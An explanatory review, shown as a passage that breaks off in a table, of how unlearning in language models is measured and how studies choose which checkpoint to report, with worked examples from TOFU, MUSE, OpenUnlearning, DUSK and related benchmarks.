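# Choosing and reporting unlearned language models: whether the same metrics can serve model selection and final evaluation

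## What do unlearning metrics measure, and what two jobs are they given?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a chosen part of its training data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, traces much of the demand to law: Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Other work targets a body of knowledge, such as hazardous biology, rather than particular documents. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch would be the surest method, but it is too expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters (Lizzo and Heck, 2026, *Unlearning in LLMs*). Practical methods therefore edit the existing model and try to approximate the result of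 retraining.

Ren and colleagues write this aim as an optimisation problem:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $p^*$ is the output distribution of a model retrained without the unwanted data, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that an unlearning algorithm can reach, and $D$ is a distance measure that the formula does not specify. Most metrics in use are partial substitutes for $D$, and they give conflicting results because each covers a different part of a model's behaviour.

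*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, the de facto testbed for language models. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Since the authors do not exist, a language model can only have learned about them from these 4,000 pairs. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. In the largest task, forget10, the forget set (what the model should forget) contains the 400 pairs about 20 authors. The other 3,600 pairs form the retain set, which the model should handle as well as before. The dataset is small enough that anyone can also fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the retain set alone. This retrained model, called the "retain model" in many papers, shows how a model behaves when it has never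 learned about the 20 authors.

A second benchmark, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tests the removal of real text, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, from models with 7 billion parameters. The news task also includes a holdout set of similar articles that the model never trained on. Some of the metrics below require such a set.

### Why one method yields many models

Six methods recur in the literature. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise the model's loss on the forget set. GradDiff (gradient difference) does the same while training normally on the retain set, to protect the model's other knowledge and abilities. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget-set answers as rejected responses and lowers their probability relative to the starting model, which degrades the model far more slowly than gradient ascent does. SimNPO is a variant that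 uses length-adjusted probabilities and a fixed offset instead of the comparison with the starting model. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random vector and holds its activations on retain-set text in place. "I don't know" training teaches the model to answer forget-set questions with a refusal.

Each of these methods requires choosing a learning rate, usually a weight on the retain-set term, and often one or two constants in the loss. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) allotted 27 tuning trials to each of eight methods in *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework that runs many methods and metrics on common benchmarks. The choice of how many epochs to train multiplies the number of candidate models again, and more training does not always mean more forgetting. When Maini and colleagues trained models with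 GradDiff and "I don't know" training, forgetting first improved while general performance fell sharply, and later epochs partly reversed both changes. Stopping such a run at a different epoch therefore yields a noticeably different model.

### Selection and final evaluation

The selection metric is the measure used to choose one checkpoint from these candidates. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model with its own settings and stopping point. Lee and colleagues, for instance, ran gradient ascent and NPO for up to ten epochs and stopped at the first epoch in which question-answering performance on the retain set fell below the retrained model's. If that never happened, they used the checkpoint from the tenth epoch.

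Final evaluation comes after selection and supports a claim made to people who did not choose the model. Readers of a paper want to know whether one method beats another. A person whose records are in the forget set wants to know whether the deployed model can still repeat them or reveal that it was trained on them. A regulator may want evidence that a developer has honoured a deletion request. Lee and colleagues distinguish what data owners expect (no verbatim copying, no remaining knowledge, no trace of membership in the training data) from what the company deploying the model expects, which is that the model will maintain its general performance after large and repeated removals.

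Selection and final evaluation place different requirements on a metric. A selection metric has to rank candidates sensibly, with little compute and whatever data and tools the developer has available. A final metric has to measure what it is claimed to measure, and its value on the chosen model should not be good merely because the developer picked the checkpoint that scored well on it. One metric can do both jobs, and often does. MUSE uses question-answering on the retain set to decide when to stop unlearning, then reports it as the measure of preserved utility. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a single metric, extraction strength, to tune methods and to compare them. Dorna and colleagues say it is still unsettled which metrics may guide selection and whether those must differ from the ones on the leaderboard.

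### Scores computed on the forget set alone

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is its correct answer, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and generates.

Answer probability is the most direct score. Maini and colleagues normalise it for length,

$$P(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

so that a long answer does not look forgotten merely because it multiplies many probabilities together. A low value means that the model has become unlikely to produce this wording. It may still produce the fact in other words.

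ROUGE compares texts instead of probabilities. The model writes an answer $f(x)$, normally by greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest next token), and ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer covered by the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}(f(x), y)}{|y|}$$

with lengths counted here in words. One of TOFU's answers reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Suppose an unlearned model replies with the same sentence but ends it with "Romance". Eight of the ten reference words match, so the score is 0.8, although the only fact in the answer is wrong. Dorna and colleagues warn of exactly this with TOFU's wordy answers. MUSE uses a relative of this score, ROUGE-L F1, for verbatim memorization, where the model must continue a passage from the forget set, and it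 scores answers to questions about the text by ROUGE too.

Exact memorization (EM) goes token by token. At each position the evaluator supplies the question and all the correct tokens so far, and checks whether the model's top guess $\hat{y}_k$ for the next one is right:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_k = y_k\}$$

Extraction strength (ES) looks at how much help the model needs before it can finish alone. Let $k^*$ be the smallest number of answer tokens that the evaluator must supply before greedy decoding reproduces the whole remainder word for word. Then

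$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{|y|}$$

If each word counts as one token, the Montenegro answer has 10 tokens. If the model needs the first 4 to complete the answer correctly, ES is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. If it needs 9, ES is 0.1, and if it needs none, ES is 1.

EM and ES can differ widely on the same answer. If unlearning destroys only the model's prediction of the ninth word, "Historical", in a ten-word answer, EM is 0.9 because nine of the ten guesses are right. ES is 0.1 because the model cannot finish the sentence until the evaluator has supplied that ninth word. ES is the more accurate figure when the fact sits at the end of a formulaic sentence. If the model had lost only the first word, "Carmen", both scores would be 0.9, so ES depends heavily on where the damage occurs.

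The truth ratio drops the original wording and compares a paraphrase of the correct answer with false answers in the same format. Maini and colleagues divide wrong by right:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a} \mid x)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid x)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is the paraphrase and $\mathcal{A}$ a set of five false answers. The point is to catch a model that no longer recites the answer but still prefers it to the alternatives. Dorna and colleagues changed the formula to

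$$\text{Truth ratio} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{incorrect})}$$

which runs the other way. With a probability of 0.3 for the correct answer and 0.1 for the false ones, TOFU's version gives 0.33 and OpenUnlearning's gives 0.75. A model with no preference scores 1 on TOFU's version and 0.5 on OpenUnlearning's. Anyone comparing truth ratios across papers has to check which formula is behind them.

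All these scores can be computed from just the model and the forget set, except the truth ratio, which also needs some rewritten answers. They are not equally reliable. ROUGE and ES, for example, depend on greedy decoding, and *Leak@k* reports that supposedly forgotten information resurfaces when the model samples its answers at random, as deployed systems commonly do.

### Scores that need a reference

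A model that never saw the forget set can still answer some questions about it, so a low score there does not by itself show that unlearning went well. In MUSE's news task, the starting model scores 63.9 out of 100 on questions about the forget set, and a model retrained without that data scores 33.1. Gradient ascent reduces the score to 0, but it also reduces question-answering on the retain set to 0. Scoring below the retrained model on the forget set is over-forgetting, and detecting it requires some reference for how a model that never saw the data would score.

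TOFU's forget quality uses the retrained model as that reference. The evaluator computes the truth ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one, and compares the two collections of values by a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D_{\text{KS}} = \sup_t \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(t) - F_{\text{retrained}}(t) \right|$$

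Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. A high value is good because it means the test cannot distinguish the models. Before any unlearning, a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on all of TOFU scores about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on forget10. Maini and colleagues preferred the truth ratio to raw probability here because two retrained models that differ only in random seed can assign different absolute probabilities to the same answers.

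A p-value is an awkward score, though, because it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. The same gap gives a higher p-value on the 40 questions of the two-author task than on the 400 of forget10. A high p-value also means only that the test detected no difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that none exists.

Membership inference scores measure privacy by testing whether an attacker can tell examples the model trained on from examples it did not, typically by looking for unusually low loss. The evaluator runs the attack on the forget set and a holdout set and reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which summarises how well the attack separates the two groups across all thresholds. A value of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing. OpenUnlearning includes several of these attacks, and MUSE uses one, Min-K% Prob, which focuses on the tokens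 to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

The holdout set must resemble the forget set in every respect except training, or the attack will pick up differences in topic or date. Dorna and colleagues had to generate new fictitious authors with TOFU's original prompts to get one. MUSE corrects for any leftover mismatch by dividing through by the retrained model's AUC:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearned}}) - \text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrained}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrained}})}$$

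The target PrivLeak is zero. Lee and colleagues orient the AUC so that a model that still recognises the forget set scores near 0, so a large negative PrivLeak indicates too little forgetting and a large positive one indicates over-forgetting. On the news task, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47 and the starting model's is close to 0, which gives the starting model a PrivLeak of −99.8%. GradDiff overshoots to +108.1%. Its loss on the forget set is so abnormally high that it reveals which data was in that set.

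### Utility and the harmonic mean

The remaining scores cover what the model should keep. TOFU's model utility combines answer probability, ROUGE and the truth ratio (rescaled so that higher is better), each measured on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on questions about world facts. That makes nine numbers, and Maini and colleagues take their harmonic mean:

$$\text{HM}(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_n}}$$

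The arithmetic mean can stay high even when one of the nine numbers is very low. If eight of them are 0.9 and the last is 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

Dorna and colleagues use the harmonic mean throughout. Their utility score combines model utility with fluency, a classifier's judgement of whether the model's replies to forget-set prompts are gibberish. The check is needed: one unlearned model in the TOFU experiments answered a question about an author's career by trailing off into "running running running". Their forgetting score is

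$$\text{HM}(1 - \text{ES},\; 1 - \text{EM},\; 1 - \text{Para. Prob.},\; 1 - \text{Truth ratio})$$

where Para. Prob. is the probability of a paraphrased correct answer. Confusingly, their tables label this score "Memorization", although a higher value means that less of the forget set remains. A separate privacy score measures how closely the model matches the retrained one under four membership inference attacks.

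The harmonic mean penalizes components that are too low but not ones that are too high. On OpenUnlearning's forgetting score, the starting model gets 0.00 and the retrained model gets 0.31, presumably because a model that has learned the style of TOFU's answers can guess many of their words without knowing the authors they describe. A score far above 0.31 therefore indicates over-forgetting, yet it still counts as better.

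What each measure requires limits where it can serve, since a retrained model rarely exists outside a benchmark.

| Score | A high value means | Retrained model needed? | Held-out data needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, ROUGE, EM, ES (on the forget set) | more of the forget set remains | no | no |
| Truth ratio, TOFU version | less of the forget set remains | no | no |
| Truth ratio, OpenUnlearning version | more of the forget set remains | no | no |
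| Forget quality | harder to tell from the retrained model | yes | no |
| Membership inference AUC | depends on orientation; 0.5 is the ideal | often, to calibrate | yes |
| PrivLeak | over-forgetting; 0 is the ideal | yes | yes |
| Model utility | other abilities survive | no | no, but it needs retain-set and general-knowledge questions |

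## How do studies choose the checkpoint they report?

The field has no accepted rule for choosing which checkpoint to report. Dorna and colleagues write that the question "remains unanswered". They raise it as a criticism of Wang and colleagues and concede that it applies, to a smaller degree, to their own benchmark. In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, they describe the ranking of methods as "highly variable" and heavily dependent on model tuning, but propose no selection rule.

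Research groups set their own rules for choosing a checkpoint. Some report the final model from a fixed schedule. Others choose the checkpoint with the best score, often on a metric they also report in their results table.

### Training for a fixed number of steps

The simplest practice is to fix the length of training in advance and report the final model. *H2DF* (Yao, 2026) does this on TOFU. The paper introduces an unlearning method of the same name and compares it with gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO. Every TOFU run had to forget 10 of the 200 authors and lasted 500 steps at one learning rate. The paper states no rule for choosing among intermediate checkpoints.

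A fixed schedule prevents researchers from picking a flattering checkpoint, provided they settle the schedule before seeing any results. However, the same number of steps can produce very different amounts of forgetting. Yao repeated the TOFU runs with three random seeds. For gradient ascent, the average loss on the forget set was 1.595 with a standard deviation of 0.196, and the loss on the retain set varied almost as much. For GradDiff, the standard deviation on the forget set was only 0.043. Stopping gradient ascent at step 500 may therefore produce much more or much less forgetting in one run than in another with identical settings.

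The schedule also stops each method at a different stage of unlearning. In the runs with seed 42, SimNPO finished with a loss of 1.643 on the forget set and 1.365 on the retain set, while GradDiff finished at 1.538 and 1.220. SimNPO had forgotten more, but it had also done more damage to the knowledge the model was meant to keep. It might have matched GradDiff on both losses if Yao had stopped it earlier, but we can't tell from the two endpoints alone.

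### Choosing by the score that will be reported

The opposite approach is to run many settings and keep the one with the best result. Wang and colleagues do this using extraction strength to measure both forgetting and utility. They calibrate the models by mixing weights before comparing them. Dorna and colleagues object that nobody has shown that extraction strength captures every aspect of unlearning. It includes no privacy measure that would expose over-forgetting and no check that the model still writes fluent replies to forget-set prompts.

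Their own rule uses a broader score, keeping the candidate with the highest harmonic mean of the forgetting and utility scores. For NPO, for example, they try three learning rates, three weights on the retain-set term and three values of a constant in the loss, which makes 27 candidates. They allot 27 trials to every method, but the settings they list give 27 combinations for only five of the eight. SimNPO has 24, and GradDiff and the simpler version of "I don't know" training have 20 each. The difference is small, but a method with more trials has a slightly better chance of scoring well by luck.

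Dorna and colleagues use the forgetting and utility scores for both tuning and final evaluation. Their overall final score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, utility and privacy, a method they take from the unlearning challenge at SemEval-2025, a language-technology competition. They leave privacy out of the tuning because their privacy measures require a retrained model and a holdout set.

Because a harmonic mean penalizes only low scores, this rule can favour over-forgetting. The retrained model, with 0.31 for forgetting and 0.99 for utility, would score 0.47. The GradDiff checkpoint that Dorna and colleagues report, with 0.97 and 0.79, would score 0.87. If a sweep produced a perfect imitation of the retrained model, this rule would reject it in favour of a candidate that had forgotten far too much.

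### Stopping when utility falls too far

In a combined score, strong forgetting can make up for lost utility. Researchers who want to prevent this can set a limit on utility loss instead. Dorna and colleagues do so in a separate test of how reliable the metrics are, excluding every unlearned model that has lost more than 20% of its utility because such a model would be unusable in practice.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) use a utility threshold as a stopping rule in DUSK, a benchmark in which the forget set and the retain set overlap. They invented 120 professors and wrote about them in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear nowhere else. One document is the forget set, and an ideal method would remove information about the 12 professors unique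 to it while preserving information about the other 108, including the 60 who appear in every document.

Unique Retain Knowledge is a model's ROUGE-L score on questions about those 48. The model scores 88.7 before unlearning, and the retrained model scores 84.8. Jeung and colleagues stop each unlearning method at the first epoch in which this score falls below 70. They chose a common threshold because results depend heavily on the number of epochs, and they wanted to compare all nine methods at similar levels of utility.

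The reported models' scores range from 69.6 for NPO to 50.7 for TAU, a method that combines gradient ascent on the most memorized examples with a direct subtraction from the model's weights. The scores differ this much because the rule selects the first checkpoint past the threshold, and one epoch of training can carry a model well beyond it.

This limits which comparisons are fair. It is reasonable to compare NPO with the task vector method, which uses only the subtraction, because they stop at similar retain scores, 69.6 and 69.1. The task vector model scores 35.3 on questions about the forgotten professors and the NPO model scores 43.0, so the task vector model has forgotten more. It has also lost more of the shared knowledge, scoring 62.4 to NPO's 73.4. Plain gradient ascent has the lowest score on the forgotten professors, 24.3, but its retain score is 52.5, so it is unknown whether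 it would still score lowest at a retain score of 69.

MUSE's stopping rule works the same way, and its gradient ascent checkpoint for the news articles overshot the threshold and scored 0. Saving several checkpoints per epoch and reporting the last one above the threshold, instead of the first one below it, would reduce the problem.

An advantage of these stopping rules is that they don't use the forget set, so the reported forgetting scores are not the best of many attempts. DUSK uses the retain score for both selection and reporting, but it doesn't use the scores on the forgotten professors to choose the checkpoint.

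### Fresh questions with the same criterion

A developer can also use the same criterion for model selection and final evaluation but ask different questions in each. *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues, 2026) aims to make language models talk about products without bringing up a particular brand. The model should avoid both the brand's name and its trade dress, the distinctive details that identify a brand, such as Coca-Cola's contoured bottle and white script. The benchmark has more than 5,300 prompts covering 20 brands.

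They divide their data into three splits. The training split contains questions to forget and questions to retain. They use a small validation split for each brand only to choose hyperparameters for the baselines, which are existing unlearning methods. They then compare all methods on an evaluation split that no method used for training or search.

Their own method, MUTE, leaves the model's weights alone and searches for a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each question. Its candidates are therefore instructions instead of checkpoints, but the selection problem is the same. One language model writes up to 24 instructions. The target model answers the training questions under each of them, and another language model acts as a judge of the answers. The five best instructions become the starting point for the next round. After four rounds and at most 96 instructions,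 the search returns the one with the highest value of

$$F(p) = \frac{2\,(1 - L(p))\,R(p)}{(1 - L(p)) + R(p)}$$

where $L(p)$ is the share of forget questions on which the model leaks the brand under instruction $p$, and $R(p)$ is the share of 300 retain questions that it answers correctly. An instruction with 10% leakage and 80% correct answers scores about 0.85. One that made the model refuse every question would have no leakage, but it would have no correct answers either and would score 0.

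Like Dorna and colleagues' rule, this one uses a harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, but the important difference is that the selected instruction is evaluated on new questions. The highest of 96 scores is likely to be partly luck, so the selected instruction's score on the training questions probably overstates how well it works. Reporting its score on new questions removes that bias.

Ożóg and colleagues define a leak the same way in the search and the final evaluation, so errors in the criterion affect both. Suppose the judge misses a certain kind of hint at Coca-Cola. The search will then tend to favour instructions that lead the model to hint in that way, and the final leakage rate will not include those hints. The shared definition also complicates the comparison with the baselines, because MUTE optimises the leakage criterion directly, while methods such as NPO and SimNPO train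 on a loss that affects leakage only indirectly. Response quality is a cleaner final measure in this study because it is evaluated separately and not used to choose the instruction.

### A separate criterion, fixed in advance

On MUSE's news articles, Yao goes further and selects the checkpoint by a quantity outside the benchmark's official metrics. The criterion comes from how H2DF works. H2DF gives each forget example $i$ a target range $[a_i, b_i]$ for its loss and largely stops pushing the loss up once it enters that range, whereas gradient ascent never stops. To set the range, Yao measures the original model's loss on similar texts it never trained on. In the news experiments, $a_i$ is the median of those losses and $b_i$ is their 90th percentile.

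If $s_i$ is the current loss on example $i$, averaged over its tokens, the training objective for a batch $B_f$ of forget examples is

$$\frac{1}{|B_f|} \sum_{i \in B_f} \left[ h(a_i - s_i) + 0.5\, h(s_i - b_i) \right]$$

apart from a small penalty on the size of the weight changes. The function $h$ is a smoothed version of $\max(0, u)$, so it is close to zero when its argument is well below zero. The left-hand term raises losses that are below the range, and the right-hand term pulls back losses that have gone above it.

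Yao uses the same targets to select a checkpoint. For each saved checkpoint, Yao measures the share of a fixed validation set of 200 forget examples whose loss is still below their own lower target $a_i$, and reports the checkpoint where that share is closest to one half. One half is a natural choice because the lower target is a median, so a model that treated the forget set like unseen text should leave about half of it below target. Yao fixed this rule before the full evaluation to avoid selecting directly on the test metrics, and describes it as a practical heuristic but does not claim it is optimal.

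In the main run, 57.5% of the validation examples were below target at step 40 and 28% at step 50, so the rule selected step 40. The ten additional steps in a fixed 50-step schedule would have reduced utility considerably, raising the loss on the retain set from 1.598 to 1.852.

However, the criterion checks only one point of the distribution. If the losses on the forget set resembled those on unseen text, roughly 50% of them would be below the target range, 40% inside it and 10% above. At step 40, 57.5% were below the range, 12.5% inside it and 30% above. Many examples had gone straight past the range, while most of the others had not reached it.

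A rule that selects the closest checkpoint will return one even when all of them are poor. With another random seed, the selected checkpoint still had 93% of the examples below target, and its loss on the forget set was 0.956, compared with about 1.53 for the other two seeds. Researchers would catch such a case if they set a tolerance around one half and declared the run a failure when the share of examples below target fell outside it.

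Yao also reports MUSE's official metrics for the main run, and these reveal what the selection criterion missed. Verbatim memorization fell from 57.4 to 20.7, and the score on questions about the forget set fell from 64.1 to 45.8, still well above the 33.1 that MUSE gives for a retrained model. PrivLeak barely moved, from −99.8 to −96.5. Yao does not interpret its direction, but by MUSE's convention a value this negative indicates far too little forgetting. The checkpoint had looked close to its goal by the loss criterion alone. This is the best evidence among these studies for keeping some final metrics out of the selection, although it comes from a single run.

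The separation is incomplete because Yao also reports the share of forget examples inside the target range, which depends on the same targets as the selection rule and H2DF's training objective. This overlap did not visibly help H2DF, which had 13.1% of the examples inside the range, compared with 14.4% for SimNPO. A poor match between the forget set and the unseen texts is a more serious risk. Yao warns that even a large calibration set can define the wrong target if it is mismatched, and the selection rule would not reveal the mistake because it relies on the same target.

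### The worst result across several audits

An unlearned model can look safe on one measure and leak forgotten information on another. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026) studies this problem in teams of copies of one unlearned model. Three copies, the proposers, each write a message in response to a question, and a fourth combines the messages into a final answer. The final answer may be a refusal even though the messages contain the forgotten fact. The fact may also be spread across the messages. For example, if one message gives the year of a date, another the month and another the day, a reader needs all three to learn the full date.

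The paper's method therefore relies on seven audits. Two of them score the model's answers directly, once when it works alone and once when it works as a team. For the other five, a separate model with fixed weights, the reader, tries to reconstruct the forgotten answer. It sees one proposer's message in three of these audits, all three messages in another, and the whole exchange, final answer included, in the last. Write $R_f(\theta, a)$ for the average score of audit $a$ on model $\theta$, where a higher value means that more of the forgotten material is recoverable. On validation data, the researchers select

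$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{a} R_f(\theta, a)$$

from the candidates that satisfy

$$Q_d(\theta) \ge q_d - \epsilon_d \quad \text{and} \quad Q_c(\theta) \ge q_c - \epsilon_c$$

Here $Q_d$ and $Q_c$ measure the quality of retain-set answers when the model works alone and in a team, $q_d$ and $q_c$ are the same measurements before unlearning, and $\epsilon_d$ and $\epsilon_c$ are the losses in quality the researchers will accept.

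When the audits disagree, selecting by maximum risk can give a different result from selecting by average risk. For example, one candidate might have a risk of 0.10 on six audits and 0.45 on the one that pools all three messages, while another has 0.20 on all seven. A rule based on the average would select the first, whose average is 0.15 against 0.20. The worst-case rule would select the second, whose maximum is 0.20 against 0.45. The worst-case rule suits a setting in which an attacker can choose what to look at.

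The retention constraints also differ from DUSK's threshold. Any candidate that falls below the limit is ineligible, so the selected model cannot have overshot it on the validation data. The limits are set relative to the model before unlearning, which the developer always has. The paper uses a retrained model only for comparison.

However, the search takes more computation, because auditing a team means generating its whole exchange and then running the reader. In the paper's training comparisons, each method gets at most 18 GPU-hours, including feedback and validation. Including validation is sensible, because otherwise a method with a computationally heavy selection procedure would get more computation than the others.

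*Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* uses its audits to train the model, to decide which model to keep and to produce some of its main results. In one of those results, recovery from the whole exchange is 19.3%, compared with 41.8% after training on final answers alone. Because the same audits serve all three purposes, it is hard to tell how much the model has forgotten and how much it has adapted to the audits. The TOFU evaluation reduces this problem somewhat by using 200 held-out forget questions. Further tests with readers not used in training address it more directly, since a model that had only learned to defeat one reader should do worse against another.

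Among these rules, only MUSE's needs a retrained model to make the selection.

| Rule | Data used to select | Is the selection metric also a final metric? | Retrained model needed to select? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 500 steps (Yao, on TOFU) | none | no selection metric | no |
| Best extraction strength (Wang and colleagues) | forget and retain sets | yes | no |
| Highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility (Dorna and colleagues) | forget set and utility questions | yes; only privacy is new | no |
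| First epoch with retain-set score below the retrained model's (MUSE) | retain set | yes, for utility | yes |
| First epoch with Unique Retain Knowledge below 70 (Jeung and colleagues) | questions on retain-only facts | yes, for utility | no |
| Highest harmonic mean of non-leakage and correct answers (Ożóg and colleagues, for MUTE) | training questions | same leakage criterion, new questions | no |
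| Share below target closest to one half (Yao, on MUSE) | 200 validation examples and matched unseen texts | no, but a related share is reported | no |
| Lowest worst-case audit risk within retention limits (*Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?*) | validation data | yes, in part | no |

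## Does the selection rule change which method wins?

Dorna and colleagues rank the same eight unlearned models in two ways, and the method that comes first in one ranking comes last in the other. The models come from their benchmark, which uses TOFU's forget10 task and Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. They tuned each method on forgetting and utility only. Their main ranking scores forgetting, utility and privacy, while a second ranking in the appendix leaves out privacy.

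UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the score of each forget-set token. AltPO trains the model to favour plausible false answers, which it generated itself, over the true ones. IdkDPO trains it to favour "I don't know" over the true answer. IdkNLL is the plain "I don't know" training already described.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Score without privacy | Score with privacy |
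|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

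GradDiff leads without privacy, but with privacy it drops to last place:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.97} + \frac{1}{0.79} + \frac{1}{0.003}} \approx 0.01$$

SimNPO instead rises from sixth to first because the scores of the methods above it fall sharply. Its own score only rises from 0.49 to 0.53. The rank correlation between the two orderings is about −0.6 (1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order).

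### How privacy decides the main ranking

When one of three numbers is close to zero, their harmonic mean is at most about three times that number. A model with a privacy score of 0.06 would get only 0.16 even with perfect forgetting and utility. AltPO, IdkDPO and NPO all have a privacy score of 0.06, so they score 0.14 or 0.15 overall, about the same as IdkNLL, which has forgotten almost nothing.

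The model before unlearning has a privacy score of 0.10. By this measure, four of the eight methods moved the model further from the retrained one. The forgetting score does little to predict this. RMU and NPO have similar forgetting scores, 0.47 and 0.52, but their privacy scores are 0.50 and 0.06. At least across methods, then, tuning on forgetting and utility is a poor way to find a model with good privacy.

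SimNPO's first place is also less secure than the reversal suggests. It beats RMU by 0.01, and the table has no error bars.

### What the tuning score rewards

The ranking without privacy scores each method with the same formula that Dorna and colleagues maximised in tuning. The retrained model scores 0.47 on that formula, below six of the eight unlearned models. Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 for it in both rankings, but this appears to be its score with privacy included, copied into the ranking without privacy. A score of 0.58 would still put it below four unlearned models.

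The formula's bias towards over-forgetting is large because the retrained model has a low forgetting score and a high utility score. Let $F$ be forgetting and $U$ utility. The harmonic mean responds to small changes in the two in the ratio

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{HM} / \partial F}{\partial\, \text{HM} / \partial U} = \left(\frac{U}{F}\right)^2$$

This is (0.99/0.31)², or about 10, at the retrained model's scores. A developer whose model perfectly matched the retrained model could give up almost 0.10 of utility for every 0.01 of extra forgetting and still improve the tuning score.

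Adding privacy to the score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If RMU had kept its utility at 1.00, with everything else unchanged, its three-part score would have been 0.59, slightly above the retrained model's 0.58, even though RMU's privacy score is only half as high.

### The same checkpoints in both rankings

These two rankings show the effect of changing the final formula but not the selection rule, because they score the same eight checkpoints. Dorna and colleagues say that model selection can significantly affect rankings, but the appendix they cite has no ranking of re-selected checkpoints.

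The difference matters most for GradDiff. It came last with an over-forgetting checkpoint that had the highest tuning score among its candidates, and a candidate that forgot less might have done much better. A hypothetical candidate with a forgetting score of 0.40, a utility of 0.90 and a privacy score of 0.60 would have lost under the tuning rule, with 0.55 against the chosen checkpoint's 0.87. With privacy included, it would have scored 0.57 and won the benchmark. Dorna and colleagues have released all their unlearned checkpoints, so anyone can check whether GradDiff's sweep contained such a candidate by rescoring them, with no new unlearning.

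The tuning ranges also affect which candidates are available to select. All eight methods have a budget of 27 trials, so they get roughly the same number of attempts, but UNDIAL's learning rates span a factor of 30, while the other seven methods' learning rates span a factor of 5.

### Comparing methods at equal retention

Two unlearned models are hard to rank when one has forgotten more and the other has kept more. In their "unlearning with control" framework, Wang and colleagues first bring all the models to a similar level of retention and then compare only how much they have forgotten.

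It does this by mixing weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before unlearning and $\theta_u$ the weights after. The mixed model has weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

so $\alpha = 0$ gives back the original model and $\alpha = 1$ the unlearned one. Wang and colleagues look for the largest $\alpha$ that satisfies

$$\text{ES}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_\alpha) > \tau \cdot \text{ES}_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0)$$

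where $\text{ES}_{\text{retain}}$ is extraction strength on retain-set answers. They set $\tau$ to 0.95 for Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, and to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B, and they keep 400 retain-set examples out of the unlearning for this evaluation. Llama-2-7B starts with a retain-set ES of 0.828, so its mixture has to keep about 0.745. The comparison is then the ES of the mixed models on the forget set, where lower is better.

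Wang and colleagues argue against equalising retention by tuning each method, because small changes in the settings produce large and irregular changes in the model, and each attempt requires another unlearning run. Mixing needs only the two sets of weights. Retention falls fairly smoothly as $\alpha$ rises, so a binary search can find the right mixture after a few evaluations.

### How calibration changed the verdict on gradient ascent and NPO

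Earlier work mostly regarded gradient ascent and its variants as ineffective, and NPO as a clear improvement. Wang and colleagues tested this with three versions of gradient ascent: the plain method, GradDiff, and a version they call KL, which adds a penalty when the model's predictions on retain-set text move away from the original model's. Their results for Llama-2-7B, when the model must forget 10% of the authors, show how much the calibration matters.

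| Method | Retain-set ES, unmixed | Forget-set ES, unmixed | Retain-set ES, mixed | Forget-set ES, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.831 | n/a | n/a |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.702 | 0.492 |
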